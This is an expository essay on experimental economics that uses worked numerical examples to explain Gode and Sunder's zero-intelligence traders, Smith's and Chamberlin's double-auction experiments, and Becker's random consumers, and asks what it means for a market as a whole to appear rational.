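# Zero-intelligence traders and the apparent rationality of composite systems

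## Double auctions, gains from trade and what it means for a whole to look rational

A zero-intelligence trader is a computer program that quotes prices at random in a simulated market. The economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder made such programs well known in 1993, when they used them to replace the people in a laboratory auction. They barred the programs from making loss-making quotes, and the market still captured nearly all the available gains from trade. Their result bears on the wider question of whether a composite system, one whose behavior results from several parts and the rules that connect them, can look rational when none of its parts is. An example with six traders covers most of the market theory needed to follow the argument.

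### Three buyers and three sellers

A double auction is a market, such as a stock exchange, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade occurs when a bid meets or exceeds an ask. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, describe the continuous version, in which anyone may quote at any moment and nobody collects the orders to set a single price for everyone. An ask at or below the highest standing bid trades at that bid's price, and a bid at or above the lowest standing ask trades at that ask's price.

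In a real market, what a good is worth to each trader is private. An experimenter can get around this by assigning the amounts. Each buyer receives a value, the most a unit is worth to that buyer, and each seller receives a cost, the least that seller can accept for a unit without making a loss. If a buyer with value 10 pays 7 to a seller with cost 2, the buyer gains 3 and the seller gains 5. Economists call the total gain of 8 the surplus of the trade. It equals value minus cost, so the price affects how the surplus is divided but not its size.

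Now suppose that three buyers have values of 10, 8 and 4, that three sellers have costs of 2, 5 and 9, and that each of them can trade one unit. The total surplus is largest when the buyers with values 10 and 8 trade with the sellers with costs 2 and 5:

$$(10 + 8) - (2 + 5) = 11.$$

Either of these two buyers can trade with either of these two sellers without changing the total surplus. The buyer with value 4 and the seller with cost 9 should stay out, because the unit costs that seller more than it is worth to that buyer. Traders in the surplus-maximizing allocation are called intramarginal, and the two who should stay out are called extramarginal.

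An equilibrium price is one at which the number of units demanded equals the number supplied. At a price of 3, all three buyers want a unit but only one seller will provide it. At 8.50, two sellers are willing but only one buyer is. Any price from 5 to 8 gives two willing buyers and two willing sellers, the same four people who produce the surplus of 11. At exactly 5 or 8, one of them gains nothing and is indifferent to trading. Economists care about equilibrium prices because a single price in that range sorts the traders correctly without anyone comparing their numbers.

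But the auction's rules don't force the traders to find such a price. Suppose the buyer with value 4 bids 3 first, and the seller with cost 2, who doesn't know what the other buyers would pay, accepts. Each of them gains 1. The buyer with value 10 then buys from the seller with cost 5. This leaves the buyer with value 8 and the seller with cost 9, who can't trade profitably, so trading stops. The total surplus is 2 + 5 = 7. Allocative efficiency is the surplus a market realizes divided by the largest surplus possible, here 7/11, or 64 percent. Nobody lost money, but the market lost 4 in surplus because a unit went to the buyer who valued it at 4 instead of the buyer who valued it at 8.

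More trade can reduce the surplus even further. If the buyers with values of 10, 8 and 4 trade with the sellers with costs of 9, 5 and 2, respectively, all six can profit at suitable prices. But the total surplus is only 1 + 3 + 2 = 6, or 55 percent of the maximum, because including the extramarginal buyer and seller adds 4 of value at a cost of 9.

### From Chamberlin's classroom to Smith's auction

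Such surplus trades occurred in the first market experiments. Edward Chamberlin, who published his results in 1948, gave his Harvard students cards with values and costs and had them walk around the room and bargain in pairs. Bergstrom (2002) recounts in *Vernon Smith's Insomnia and the Dawn of Economics as Experimental Science* that different pairs agreed on substantially different prices, and that the average price was usually below the predicted one. According to Gjerstad and Shachat, the bargaining also extracted only a fraction of the available surplus. Chamberlin concluded that economists had unconsciously assumed that buyers and sellers share their knowledge of the equilibrium, which real buyers and sellers lack.

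In most of Chamberlin's 46 classroom markets, the students made more trades than the equilibrium number, and in none did they make fewer. The exact count of markets with excess trades is uncertain, since Bergstrom gave it as 39 in 2002 and as 42 in *Experimental Markets and Chamberlin's Excess Trading Conjecture* (2004). The 2004 paper also gives a short proof that the number of trades should not fall below equilibrium. If the equilibrium number is unique and a market has made fewer trades, at least one intramarginal buyer and one intramarginal seller have not traded. Every intramarginal buyer's value exceeds every intramarginal seller's cost (in the example, the lowest such value is 8 and the highest such cost is 5), so these two can still trade at a profit. Traders who continue until no profitable trade remains must therefore reach at least the equilibrium number, but the argument does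 not limit how far they can exceed it.

Chamberlin's perfect record is partly due to his own intervention, though. In four or five of the markets, he found a profitable trade that the students had missed and entered it himself at the midpoint price. Bergstrom and a colleague, who did not step in this way, saw a few classrooms fall short. The finding of excess trading has held up well. Cartwright and Cartwright (2024) analyzed 243 classroom markets from more than ten years of teaching and found too many trades in about 60 percent of them. Average prices were close to equilibrium in about 70 percent of the markets, but the data were strongly inconsistent with everyone trading at one price.

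Vernon Smith had taken part in one of Chamberlin's sessions as a student. By his own account, he decided one night in 1955 that the experiment was a good idea but used the wrong market. He reasoned that an experimenter who wanted to show that equilibrium is out of reach should test the form of trading most favorable to it. So he replaced the wandering pairs with the double auction used by stock and commodity exchanges, and ran it over several trading days, with every trader holding the same card each day. He evidently didn't expect the market to reach equilibrium, and the results shocked him.

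Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, reports ten tests. Traders knew nothing about supply or demand beyond the number on their own card and what others called out. The instructions told buyers not to pay more than their value and sellers not to accept less than their cost. In eight of the ten tests, prices converged toward the equilibrium. In the first test described, the cards allowed trades at prices between $0.75 and $3.25, and the predicted equilibrium price was $2.00. The average price rose from $1.80 in the first period to $2.03 in the fifth, while the spread of prices around $2.00 fell from 11.8 to 3.5 percent of that price. Five buyers and five sellers were extramarginal, and only one of these buyers and one of these sellers traded, once each, over all five periods.

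The cards had not settled all this in advance. Smith points out that every buyer in that market could have followed the instructions and still traded with the seller whose card bore the same number, at exactly that price. Everyone would then have traded without gaining anything. Allocative efficiency could therefore have been zero without anyone making a loss, but the actual figure was far higher.

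Two of the tests went differently. In one, all the sellers had a cost of $3.10, so the equilibrium price was also $3.10 and left them no profit. They held out for more, and prices stuck at about 20 cents above equilibrium. Smith later ran the same design with real money, including a payment of five cents per contract, and by the third period every trade took place at $3.10. In the other test, only sellers could call out prices. After an expensive first period the buyers became wary, and prices stayed below equilibrium until Smith allowed buyers to quote again. So the outcome depended on the rules for quoting and on what the traders stood to gain.

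It is harder to say how much of the contrast with Chamberlin comes from the auction itself, because Smith both made quotes public and repeated the trading days. In his first test, prices took several periods to settle, but no extramarginal trader got a contract even in the opening period, when the average price was still 20 cents from equilibrium. This hints that the auction can exclude such traders without repetition. The evidence is weak, though, because this was one small market and extramarginal traders did get contracts at the start of several other tests.

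### What "the market is rational" can mean

People who see results like these tend to call the market rational. They may mean that it realizes the available surplus, that its prices settle at equilibrium, or, more ambitiously, that the market as a whole chooses coherently, as a single sensible person would. These are different claims, and one can be true while another is false.

Efficiency does not require equilibrium prices. In the six-trader example, if the buyer with value 10 buys from the seller with cost 2 at a price of 3, and the buyer with value 8 buys from the seller with cost 5 at 7.50, the market realizes all 11 units of surplus, even though the prices are far apart and one is well outside the equilibrium range. Equilibrium prices also do not guarantee efficiency. If the buyer with value 10 buys from the seller with cost 2 at 6 and the market then closes, the trade is at an equilibrium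 price but realizes only 8 of the 11 units. Similarly, the average price and number of trades can match the prediction even when some of the wrong people trade. In the second period of another of the tests that Smith reports, 15 trades took place at an average of $3.43, against a prediction of 15 trades at $3.425, but two extramarginal buyers and one extramarginal seller were among those who traded.

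A whole pattern of choices is coherent when one fixed utility function could have produced it. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the chooser always takes the available outcome with the highest number. When outcomes are uncertain, the chooser takes the option with the highest average utility, using one set of probabilities throughout.

The standard example of inconsistent preferences is a chooser who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No numbers assigned to the three options can match these preferences, because A's number would have to be larger than itself. Suppose the chooser holds A and will pay a dollar for any swap to something it prefers. It pays a dollar to exchange A for C, another to exchange C for B, and a third to exchange B for A. It now holds what it started with and is three dollars poorer. A series of accepted trades that leaves a chooser with its original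 holding and less money is called a money pump.

A group can be vulnerable to a money pump even when none of its members is. Suppose three committee members rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each ranking is coherent, but the committee prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. Coherent parts therefore do not guarantee a coherent whole, and it would be rash to assume without checking that incoherent parts rule one out.

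For a market, the options are allocations of goods among its traders. A market that always realized the whole surplus, whichever of its six traders turned up, would be coherent, because total surplus would serve as its utility function. But a market can also be coherent without realizing any surplus, as when nobody ever trades.

There is a further reason for care with the third claim, which is that descriptions of a market as an optimizer come cheap. Smith gives one himself. Take any price P and add up the profits that all the traders would make if everyone willing to trade at P could do so, even where there are not enough partners to go round. He calls this total the virtual rent. With D(p) for the quantity demanded at price p and S(p) for the quantity supplied, it is

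$$R(P) = \int_P^{\infty} D(p)\,dp + \int_0^{P} S(p)\,dp.$$

The slope of virtual rent with respect to price is S(P) − D(P), which is zero where supply equals demand, so the equilibrium price minimizes virtual rent. The six traders illustrate this. At a price of 3, the buyers' potential gains are 7 + 5 + 1 and the one willing seller's is 1, so virtual rent is 14. At 9 it is 12. From 5 to 8 it is 11, its minimum, which equals the largest surplus the market can realize.

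A market in equilibrium is therefore the solution to a minimization problem that nobody in the market has posed. Markets in equilibrium also maximize a closely related quantity, and Smith quotes the economist Paul Samuelson's remark that "no competitor in the market will be aware of or concerned with it". Smith himself compared markets to electric circuits, in which the currents distribute themselves so as to minimize heat loss. But he noted that any problem in economic equilibrium can be written as a maximum or minimum problem, and he doubted that doing so was very useful unless the quantity in question meant something.

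Smith's experiments with students leave open whether a whole can realize the surplus, settle at equilibrium, or choose coherently when its parts do not aim at any of these. None of the students was trying to maximize the total surplus, but they were trying to make a profit, they listened to one another's quotes, and they remembered the previous day's prices. Any of these might explain the results. Smith wrote that he could imagine a real market approaching equilibrium only through some learning process of this last kind.

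## Becker's random consumers and the downward-sloping demand curve

Smith's students wanted to make money, so his auctions could not show what a market does without that motive. In the same year, 1962, the economist Gary Becker, best known for explaining discrimination, marriage and fertility as rational choices, removed the motive in a theoretical model. In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*, he studied consumers who choose their purchases at random and found that their average demand for a good still falls when its price rises.

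A demand curve gives the quantity that buyers want at each price. Economists usually derive its downward slope by assuming that each consumer picks the bundle of goods they like best among those they can afford. Becker kept the budget limit but dropped the assumption that consumers pick what they like best.

### Choosing at random along the budget line

Suppose a consumer has an income M to spend on two goods, the first at price p and the second at price q. If the consumer spends everything, the quantities x and y satisfy

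$$px + qy = M.$$

The bundles that satisfy this equation form the budget line. At one end of it the consumer buys M/p units of the first good and none of the second, and at the other end M/q units of the second and none of the first. Becker's "impulsive" consumer picks a point on the line, with every point equally likely. The quantity x is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and M/p, so its average is halfway between them:

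$$E[x] = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{M}{p} = \frac{M}{2p}.$$

With an income of 100 and a price of 5, the consumer buys between 0 and 20 units, and 10 on average. If the price rises to 10, the consumer buys between 0 and 10 units, and 5 on average. The consumer still chooses in the same way, but can no longer afford any bundle with more than 10 units.

A single consumer who makes a fresh random choice after the price doubles has a one in four chance of buying more than before. For ten independent consumers, the chance that their total purchases rise is below 1 percent, and for a hundred it is negligible. Becker wrote that what is merely more probable for one household "becomes a certainty for a large number of independent ones" (quoted in Ricottone's *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*, a set of reading notes named after Becker's paper).

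A price rise also makes consumers poorer, which could by itself reduce their purchases. Economists separate this effect from that of the change in relative prices by giving the consumer enough extra income to afford the old bundle at the new prices. Standard theory predicts that a rational consumer will then buy no more of the good whose price rose, and usually less. Becker showed that random consumers given the same compensation also buy less of it on average (Sundstrom, 2014, *Gary Becker, RIP*).

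Suppose the second good costs 5 throughout. Before the price rise, the average bundle is 10 units of each good. When the first good's price goes from 5 to 10, that bundle costs 150, so we raise the consumer's income to 150. The consumer can now buy up to 15 units of the first good or up to 30 of the second, and the average bundle is 7.5 of the first and 15 of the second. The budget line has pivoted around its old midpoint, and its new midpoint has less of the good whose price rose.

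Becker also considered "inert" consumers, who keep buying the same bundle for as long as they can afford it. Suppose many of them are spread evenly along the original budget line when the same compensated price change occurs. Those buying 10 units or fewer of the first good can keep their bundles, but those buying more than 10 have to change. If these consumers choose at random along the new line, their average purchase falls from 15 to 7.5, and the average for the whole group falls from 10 to 6.25.

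Becker treated firms similarly, but their constraint is that they cannot make losses forever. Suppose a firm's average cost per unit, in dollars, equals the number of units it makes. It can make up to 10 units without a loss at a price of $10, and up to 20 at a price of $20. If it picks its output at random within these limits, it makes 5 units on average at the lower price and 10 at the higher, so supply rises with price. Shalizi (2018), in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)*, finds this half of the argument less tidy. Becker insisted that firms have no budget constraint, which Shalizi thinks would surprise many small business owners. The constraint on losses also works only in the long run, by driving out firms that keep losing money, and does not block any particular sale.

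### A utility function that no consumer has

Now take a consumer who does have a goal, which is to make the product of the two quantities, xy, as large as possible. If this consumer spends an amount s on the first good, the quantities are s/p and (M − s)/q, so

$$xy = \frac{s(M-s)}{pq}.$$

This is largest when s = M/2, so the consumer spends half of the income on each good and buys M/(2p) units of the first. Becker's random consumers buy the same amount on average at every price and income.

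An economist who saw only the averages could fit the utility function xy to them and predict every change correctly. The averages are therefore coherent, but the random consumers don't have that utility function, and their choices don't score well on it. When both goods cost 5 and income is 100, the average bundle of 10 and 10 scores 100, the highest score possible, while the bundles the consumers choose score 67 on average.

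The uniform distribution is not essential. Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, lets the share of income that a consumer spends on the first good follow any distribution. If the average share is a, the average purchase is aM/p, which is the demand of a consumer who maximizes

$$x^{a}y^{1-a}.$$

A consumer with a Cobb-Douglas utility function spends a fixed share of income on each good. Consumers who choose at random produce the same average demand if their average share stays fixed. With an average share of 0.3 for the first good and an income of 100, average purchases are 6 units at a price of 5 and 3 units at a price of 10. Someone who fitted the function to these data might take 0.3 as a measure of how much people like the first good, when it is only the average of random draws. The result applies equally to one person who chooses many times and to many people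 who each choose once.

But Peck's proof requires the distribution of shares to stay the same when prices change. Suppose random consumers with an income of 100 spend an average of 20 percent of it on the good when its price is 5, and 60 percent when its price is 10. They then buy an average of 4 units at the lower price and 6 at the higher one, so their demand curve slopes upward even though they all stay within their budgets. Becker's argument relies heavily on the budget limit, but it also requires that the random choices not favor a good more strongly as its price rises.

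### What the demand curve leaves undetermined

Murray (2024), in *Gary Becker's irrational agents still find an equilibrium*, quotes Becker's conclusion that the evidence that households behave "as if" they were rational equally supports the claim that they behave "as if" they were irrational. Herbert Simon, a critic of the assumption of perfect rationality, had asked whether any confirmed predictions about markets depend on that assumption. *Decision making in Economics* (2020) cites Becker's result to show that the downward slope of demand does not depend on it. Utility maximization may be sufficient for the downward slope but is not necessary.

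According to Shalizi, Becker meant this as a defense of ordinary economics. If the predictions hold even when people are irrational, economists can go on assuming that people are rational. Shalizi replies that it is strange to keep an assumption because it is superfluous. He adds that Becker's argument undermines attempts to infer people's welfare from market prices and quantities, because these attempts assume that people's choices reflect what they want.

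Suppose that half of the consumers want only the first good and half want only the second, and that everyone spends all their income on the good they want. Average purchases of the first good are again M/(2p), because half the consumers buy M/p units and the rest buy none. If the same people instead choose at random, the average quantities and the demand curve stay the same, even though each person now spends, on average, half of their income on something they have no use for. An allocation is Pareto efficient if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The random allocation is not, because two people with opposite tastes could both gain by swapping their unwanted goods.

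This is why Sundstrom urges caution about Becker's line that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". He accepts it if it means that compensated demand slopes downward, but not if it means that the market is efficient. He also holds that efficiency requires individuals who optimize, which is too strong as a general rule, because Gode and Sunder's random programs captured so much of the available surplus. But the values and costs assigned to those programs limited what they could quote, whereas the behavior of Becker's consumers does not depend at all on what a good is worth to them.

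### Inconsistent individuals and shared mistakes

Individual random consumers soon contradict themselves. Economists often test for such contradictions with the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, a consumer who chooses bundle A when B is also affordable should not choose B on another occasion when A is affordable.

Before the compensated price change, both goods cost 5 per unit, and a random consumer with an income of 100 picks 4 units of the first good and 16 of the second. A bundle of 12 and 6 would have cost only 90. The price of the first good then rises to 10 and income rises to 150. The same consumer now picks 12 and 6, although 4 and 16 would have cost only 120. No single utility function under which more of each good is better can explain both choices.

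With these two budgets, one random consumer in six breaks the axiom. If each consumer faced ten such pairs of budgets, about 84 percent would break it at least once. The average bundles, which are 10 and 10 under the first budget and 7.5 and 15 under the second, satisfy it. The test only works with suitable budgets. If the price doubles without compensation, no consumer who bought any of the first good can fail, because the old bundle is no longer affordable.

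The averages look coherent only if the consumers' random choices are largely independent. If everyone copies the choices of one impulsive trendsetter, total purchases rise in a quarter of the cases when the price doubles, however many consumers there are. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) reports a related result for a more general model of choice. A population can look rational in aggregate even if all its members are fully irrational, but not if their mistakes are correlated.

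### Kirzner's objection

Later in 1962, Israel Kirzner, an economist of the Austrian school, accepted that Becker's random consumers buy less on average when a price goes up, but argued that Becker had not explained what makes prices move toward equilibrium. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, summarizes the charge as a failure to eliminate rationality, since Becker assumed that consumers take prices as given. According to an article on Econlib, Kirzner thought that not everyone in a market can take prices as given and that some people must act purposefully.

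Suppose that 100 random consumers each have an income of 100 and that 500 units are for sale. At a price of 10, the consumers want 5 units each on average, so demand matches supply. At a price of 5, they want about 1,000 units, and half of that demand goes unmet. On Kirzner's account, people learn when their plans fail. Disappointed buyers offer more, or sellers notice that they could charge more, and the price rises. But a consumer who picks bundles at random doesn't learn from a shortage. If the sellers are equally passive, the price can stay at 5 and the shortage can recur every week.

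Becker published a two-page reply in February 1963, and Kirzner wrote a rejoinder. The exchange clarified their positions but did not settle the disagreement, and Becker's reply apparently left the problem of price adjustment unanswered. Kirzner's objection does not undermine the formula M/(2p), which only describes how purchases change once a price has changed. But it does count against calling the market "quite rational" if that includes finding the equilibrium price.

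However, a mechanical procedure could also move prices, without purposeful people. Sunder writes in *The importance of structural rationality* that Becker assumed Walrasian tatonnement, an idealized auction named after the economist Léon Walras. An auctioneer announces a price and adds up what everyone wants to buy and sell, then raises the price if demand exceeds supply, lowers it if supply exceeds demand, and allows trade only when the two match. With such an auctioneer, the price would end up close to 10 without the 100 random consumers learning anything, because their average demand falls as the price rises.

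Real markets rarely have such an auctioneer, as Sunder points out, and Becker did not analyze any rules that could replace one. In his model nobody makes a bid or an ask, and nothing determines who gets the 500 units when buyers want 1,000. Gode and Sunder later addressed this gap by putting random choice into Smith's double auction.

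## Gode and Sunder's 1993 experiment with random traders

The experiment began as preparation for a course. In 1980 Sunder saw the experimental economist Charles Plott present results from double auctions. He was surprised that prices settled so quickly under rules that barely resemble those of Walras's imaginary auctioneer. He began running auctions himself and in 1984 developed software for them, Market 2001, on three linked personal computers.

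After the stock market crashed in 1987, the press and most investigators blamed program trading. Sunder was skeptical because he reasoned that if trading programs imitated human intelligence, they should produce much the same results as people, only faster. He decided to teach a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University, hoping to learn what kinds of programs make money in a double auction. He and Dhananjay Gode extended the software so that students could write programs that traded with each other.

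### From a trading class to one line of code

The students, most of them studying for an MBA, first traded by keyboard. In a 1989 session with six buyers and six sellers, theory predicted a price between $82 and $86, and prices quickly settled in the low eighties. Each student then wrote a program, and twelve of the programs traded with the same values and costs. The programs' strategies had little in common with one another or with how the students themselves had traded. The programs' prices started near $100, the midpoint of the permitted range of $0 to $200, and soon moved to the predicted level, but they kept fluctuating more than the students' prices had. The programs also made many more quotes for each trade.

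Students found it hard to write a strategy and asked Sunder for one to compete against. He and Gode wrote a single line of code that picked a price at random from those that could not bring the trader a loss. When they filled the market with twelve copies of it, prices varied more than in either of the other sessions but still ended up close to the predicted level. Allocative efficiency was around 99 percent, almost the same as when the students traded by hand.

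Gode and Sunder knew their programs did not maximize anything, so they assumed the software was faulty. They spent months checking the code, parameters and data. They found many bugs, but none changed the result. Eventually they built small mathematical models of the auction, which led to the same conclusion.

When Gode and Sunder presented the work at a conference at the University of Arizona, they heard that the result might be an artifact of the particular values and costs they had used, so they ran more simulations. *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993) reports on five markets, each with its own supply and demand.

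### Design

Each market had twelve traders, six buyers and six sellers. Gode and Sunder ran all five markets separately with ZI-U programs, ZI-C programs and graduate business students. According to Duffy (2006), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, at least one of the student sessions had a thirteenth trader, an extra buyer.

Traders could have several units to buy or sell and had to trade them in a fixed order, starting with the most profitable. In the 1989 session, for example, one seller could sell up to six units. The first would cost $34 and the second $46, and the seller could not offer the second until the first was sold. Double auctions don't need this restriction, and Duffy thinks it is quite important to the results. The restriction keeps a seller's expensive units, which may be extramarginal, off the market until the cheaper ones are sold.

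LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, reconstructed the trading rules from this article and later ones by Gode and Sunder. The main ones are as follows:

- Every bid, ask and trade was for a single unit.
- Trades took place at the price of the earlier quote.
- Each trade canceled all the other bids and asks, so the remaining traders had to quote again.
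- Nobody could resell a unit.

Gode and Sunder presented canceling the quotes as a simplification, though LiCalzi and colleagues found that it greatly affects efficiency. The ban on resale made the test harder because each unit stayed with its first buyer. If a buyer who values a unit at 4 gets it ahead of one who values it at 8, resale could correct the mistake. Leonid Hurwicz and colleagues had already proved in 1975 that with unlimited retrading, even random traders who refuse losses must eventually reach a Pareto efficient allocation if their trades don't affect third parties.

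In the market that Duffy describes, trading lasted six periods, and each trader started every period with the same values or costs. A period lasted four minutes for the students and 30 seconds for the programs. The students could quote whenever they liked, while the programs took turns in random order and so did not decide when to quote or whether to wait for a better price.

### The two algorithms

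A ZI-U buyer or seller picks any price in the permitted range, with every price equally likely:

$$\text{bid} \sim U[0,\,200], \qquad \text{ask} \sim U[0,\,200].$$

U[a, b] stands for the uniform distribution between a and b. A ZI-C buyer with value v never bids more than v, and a ZI-C seller with cost c never asks less than c:

$$\text{bid} \sim U[0,\,v], \qquad \text{ask} \sim U[c,\,200].$$

The no-loss rule is the only difference between the two. A ZI-C buyer with a value of 120 bids 60 on average, and is as likely to bid 5 as 115. It doesn't raise its bid in response to being outbid, and it keeps no record of past prices. In Gode and Sunder's definition, which LiCalzi and colleagues quote, a zero-intelligence trader "does not seek or maximize profits, and does not observe, remember or learn".

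But ZI-C traders do need some information. As Duffy points out, they must know their values and costs exactly and keep track of the units they have already traded. People don't always manage this. In some auction experiments, buyers bid more than an item was worth to them even though they had been told its exact value.

### A few quotes by hand

The six traders of the opening example show how this works. The buyers have values of 10, 8 and 4, the sellers have costs of 2, 5 and 9, and the largest possible surplus is 11. Suppose that the highest permitted price is 12 and that all six are ZI-C traders. One possible run is:

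| Trader | Permitted quotes | Quote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, value 8 | 0 to 8 | bids 3.10 | best bid |
| Seller, cost 9 | 9 to 12 | asks 10.40 | best ask |
| Buyer, value 4 | 0 to 4 | bids 2.20 | no effect |
| Seller, cost 5 | 5 to 12 | asks 7.60 | new best ask |
| Buyer, value 10 | 0 to 10 | bids 8.30 | trade at 7.60, other quotes canceled |
| Seller, cost 2 | 2 to 12 | asks 6.10 | best ask |
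| Seller, cost 9 | 9 to 12 | asks 11.00 | no effect |
| Buyer, value 4 | 0 to 4 | bids 3.50 | best bid |
| Buyer, value 8 | 0 to 8 | bids 6.90 | trade at 6.10 |

The buyer with value 10 bids 8.30 but pays 7.60, because the ask came earlier. This trade produces a surplus of 5 and the other produces 6, so the market realizes the full surplus of 11. The remaining buyer, with value 4, and seller, with cost 9, cannot trade because the buyer never bids above 4 and the seller never asks below 9.

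If the seller with cost 2 had asked 3.20 instead of 6.10, and the buyer with value 4 had then bid 3.50, that buyer would have bought the unit at 3.20 and efficiency would have fallen to 64 percent, as in the opening example. This was unlikely because, faced with an ask of 3.20, the buyer with value 4 bids enough to trade only 20 percent of the time, while the buyer with value 8 does so 60 percent of the time.

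ZI-U traders' quotes don't depend on their values or costs. The seller with cost 9 might ask 3, and the buyer with value 4 might bid 7. They trade at 3, so the buyer gains 1 and the seller loses 6. For any ZI-U buyer and seller, there is an even chance that their quotes will cross, so if the period is long enough, everyone trades. Efficiency is then 55 percent, as in the opening example, regardless of who trades with whom.

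### How efficient the markets were

Duffy reports the mean efficiency of each population, averaged over the five markets:

| Population | Mean efficiency over the five markets |
|---|---|
| ZI-U programs | 78.3% |
| ZI-C programs | 98.7% |
| Students | 97.6% |

The ZI-U traders' average efficiency of 78.3 percent across the five markets is surprisingly high for traders who ignore what a unit is worth to them or what it costs. The six-trader example suggests why. When all the ZI-U traders trade, the intramarginal ones produce the full surplus, and the market loses only what the extramarginal ones waste. If the most expensive seller has a cost of 6 instead of 9, the largest possible surplus is still 11, but the surplus when everyone trades rises from 6 to 9, and efficiency rises from 55 to 82 percent. If there are no extramarginal traders, efficiency is 100 percent when everyone trades.

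The ZI-U score therefore depends mostly on the values and costs the experimenter assigns, and can be very good or very bad. With a price ceiling of 25 and a cost of 20 for the most expensive seller, the six traders would exchange units worth 22 at a cost of 27, a surplus of −5. ZI-C traders can't produce a negative surplus, because they trade only at prices between the seller's cost and the buyer's value.

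The no-loss rule accounts for only part of the 98.7 percent. The right baseline is the result for the ZI-U traders, who had the same auction and the same values and costs but no such rule. The rule raised the share of surplus realized by 20.4 percentage points, which recovered about 94 percent of what the ZI-U traders had failed to realize.

The ZI-C programs' efficiency was 1.1 points higher than the students'. This difference is too small to show that random quoting beats thinking, especially as the programs and the students had different amounts of time and quoted at very different speeds. More importantly, the programs left only 1.3 percent of the surplus unrealized, so even perfect traders could not have scored more than 1.3 points higher. Efficiency in these five markets was therefore a poor measure of what intelligence can add.

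The result does not depend on Gode and Sunder's software. LiCalzi and colleagues simulated markets of 200 ZI-C traders with one unit each and randomly drawn values and costs. In 500 runs with quotes canceled after each trade, efficiency averaged 91 percent and ranged from 76 to 98 percent. They regard this as a match with the 1993 results, although the average is several points lower. Part of the reason may be that they ended a session once every waiting trader had quoted, whereas Gode and Sunder let the programs keep quoting until time ran out.

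### Prices within a period

The three populations' prices differed more than their efficiency would suggest. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (Niu and Parsons, 2018) describes the results in one of the five markets. The ZI-U traders' prices showed little pattern and did not tend toward any particular level. The students' prices settled near equilibrium after some initial adjustment. The ZI-C prices fluctuated more than the students' and did not improve from one period to the next, but within each period they moved slowly toward equilibrium.

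The range of prices narrows within a period even though ZI-C traders can't learn where the equilibrium is. Buyers with high values tend to bid high and sellers with low costs tend to ask low, so these traders usually trade early and drop out. The remaining traders have values and costs closer to the equilibrium price. Among the six traders, the first price can be anywhere from 2 to 10. If the buyer with value 10 and the seller with cost 2 trade first, the next price must lie between 5 and 8, which is the equilibrium range. When the next period begins, all traders get their original values and costs back, and the first price can again be anywhere from 2 to 10.

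Gode and Sunder called this pattern convergence, a description that Gjerstad and Shachat reject. Either way, the process differs from the one in Smith's auctions, where opening prices were usually closer to equilibrium on later days than on the first. Unlike ZI-C traders, who start from scratch each day, human traders carry something over from one day to the next.

### Who got the profits

Efficiency measures the total surplus but not how traders divide it. Gode and Sunder therefore also measured profit dispersion, which Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, defines as

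$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - \pi_i)^2}.$$

Here n is the number of traders, a_i is the profit that trader i made, and π_i is the profit that trader i would have made at the equilibrium price. Dispersion is zero if all traders earn their equilibrium profit, and grows as their profits move further above or below that level.

At an equilibrium price of 6.50, the middle of the range from 5 to 8, the buyer with value 10 in the example would make 3.50 and the seller with cost 5 would make 1.50. In the run above they traded at 7.60, so the buyer made 1.10 less than at equilibrium and the seller 1.10 more. The other pair traded at 6.10, so the buyer made 0.40 more and the seller 0.40 less. The two traders left over made nothing, as they would have at equilibrium. Profit dispersion is about 0.68.

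If the same pairs had traded at 9.50 and 2.50, efficiency would still have been 100 percent, but dispersion would have been about 2.89. Nobody would have lost money, but purely by chance, the buyer with value 10 would have made only 0.50, while the buyer with value 8 would have made 5.50.

Ladley reports that profit dispersion was significantly higher among the ZI-U traders than among either the ZI-C traders or the students. This is to be expected, because ZI-U traders can make large losses, which are large gains for whoever trades with them. Dispersion also had a weak tendency to fall from period to period among the students but not among the programs, a difference that was attributed to memory or strategy. So the students' intelligence affected prices and the division of the surplus more than the size of the surplus.

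### What Gode and Sunder concluded

Gode and Sunder subtitled their article *Market as a Partial Substitute for Individual Rationality*. They concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure and does not depend on the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning. They estimated that human motives and abilities have at best a "second-order" effect on efficiency. They also argued that Adam Smith's invisible hand, the idea that people who pursue their own interests can benefit society without intending to, can produce aggregate rationality "not only from individual rationality but also from individual irrationality".

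The measurements support the claim about learning and intelligence well, at least for the five markets tested, because the ZI-C traders had neither and their markets were as efficient as those with students. The measurements support the claim about "aggregate rationality" only if the term means realizing the available surplus. Gode and Sunder did not test whether the market as a whole chooses coherently, and the example gives some reason to doubt that it does. With the same six ZI-C traders, the second unit can go to the buyer with value 8 in one period and to the buyer with value 4 in the next, depending on the random draws.

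The claim about structure is harder to assess because Gode and Sunder used the same rules for matching and pricing quotes with all three populations. Efficiency still differed by 20 points between the two kinds of program, because only one kind was subject to the no-loss rule. Gode and Sunder treated this rule as a discipline that the market imposes on its traders, so they credited its effect to the market. If the rule belongs to the traders instead, as Gjerstad and Shachat argue, the 20 points are the benefit of a small amount of individual rationality.

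The no-loss rule can't fully explain the high efficiency either. In Smith's first market, traders could have avoided every loss and still realized no surplus, if each buyer had traded with a seller whose cost equaled the buyer's value. ZI-C traders are free to make such trades, but in the double auction they rarely make enough of them to lower efficiency much. The high efficiency must therefore come from the no-loss rule and the auction together, and the 1993 comparison can't separate their contributions. Separating them would require keeping the same traders and changing the auction.

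Random traders are useful, Ladley explains, because they help separate the effects of a market's rules from the effects of strategy. Gode and Sunder did not intend theirs to describe how people behave. If random traders fail to reproduce something that happens in a human market, the rules alone can't explain it. In the five markets, they reproduced the high efficiency but not the improvement in students' prices from one period to the next.

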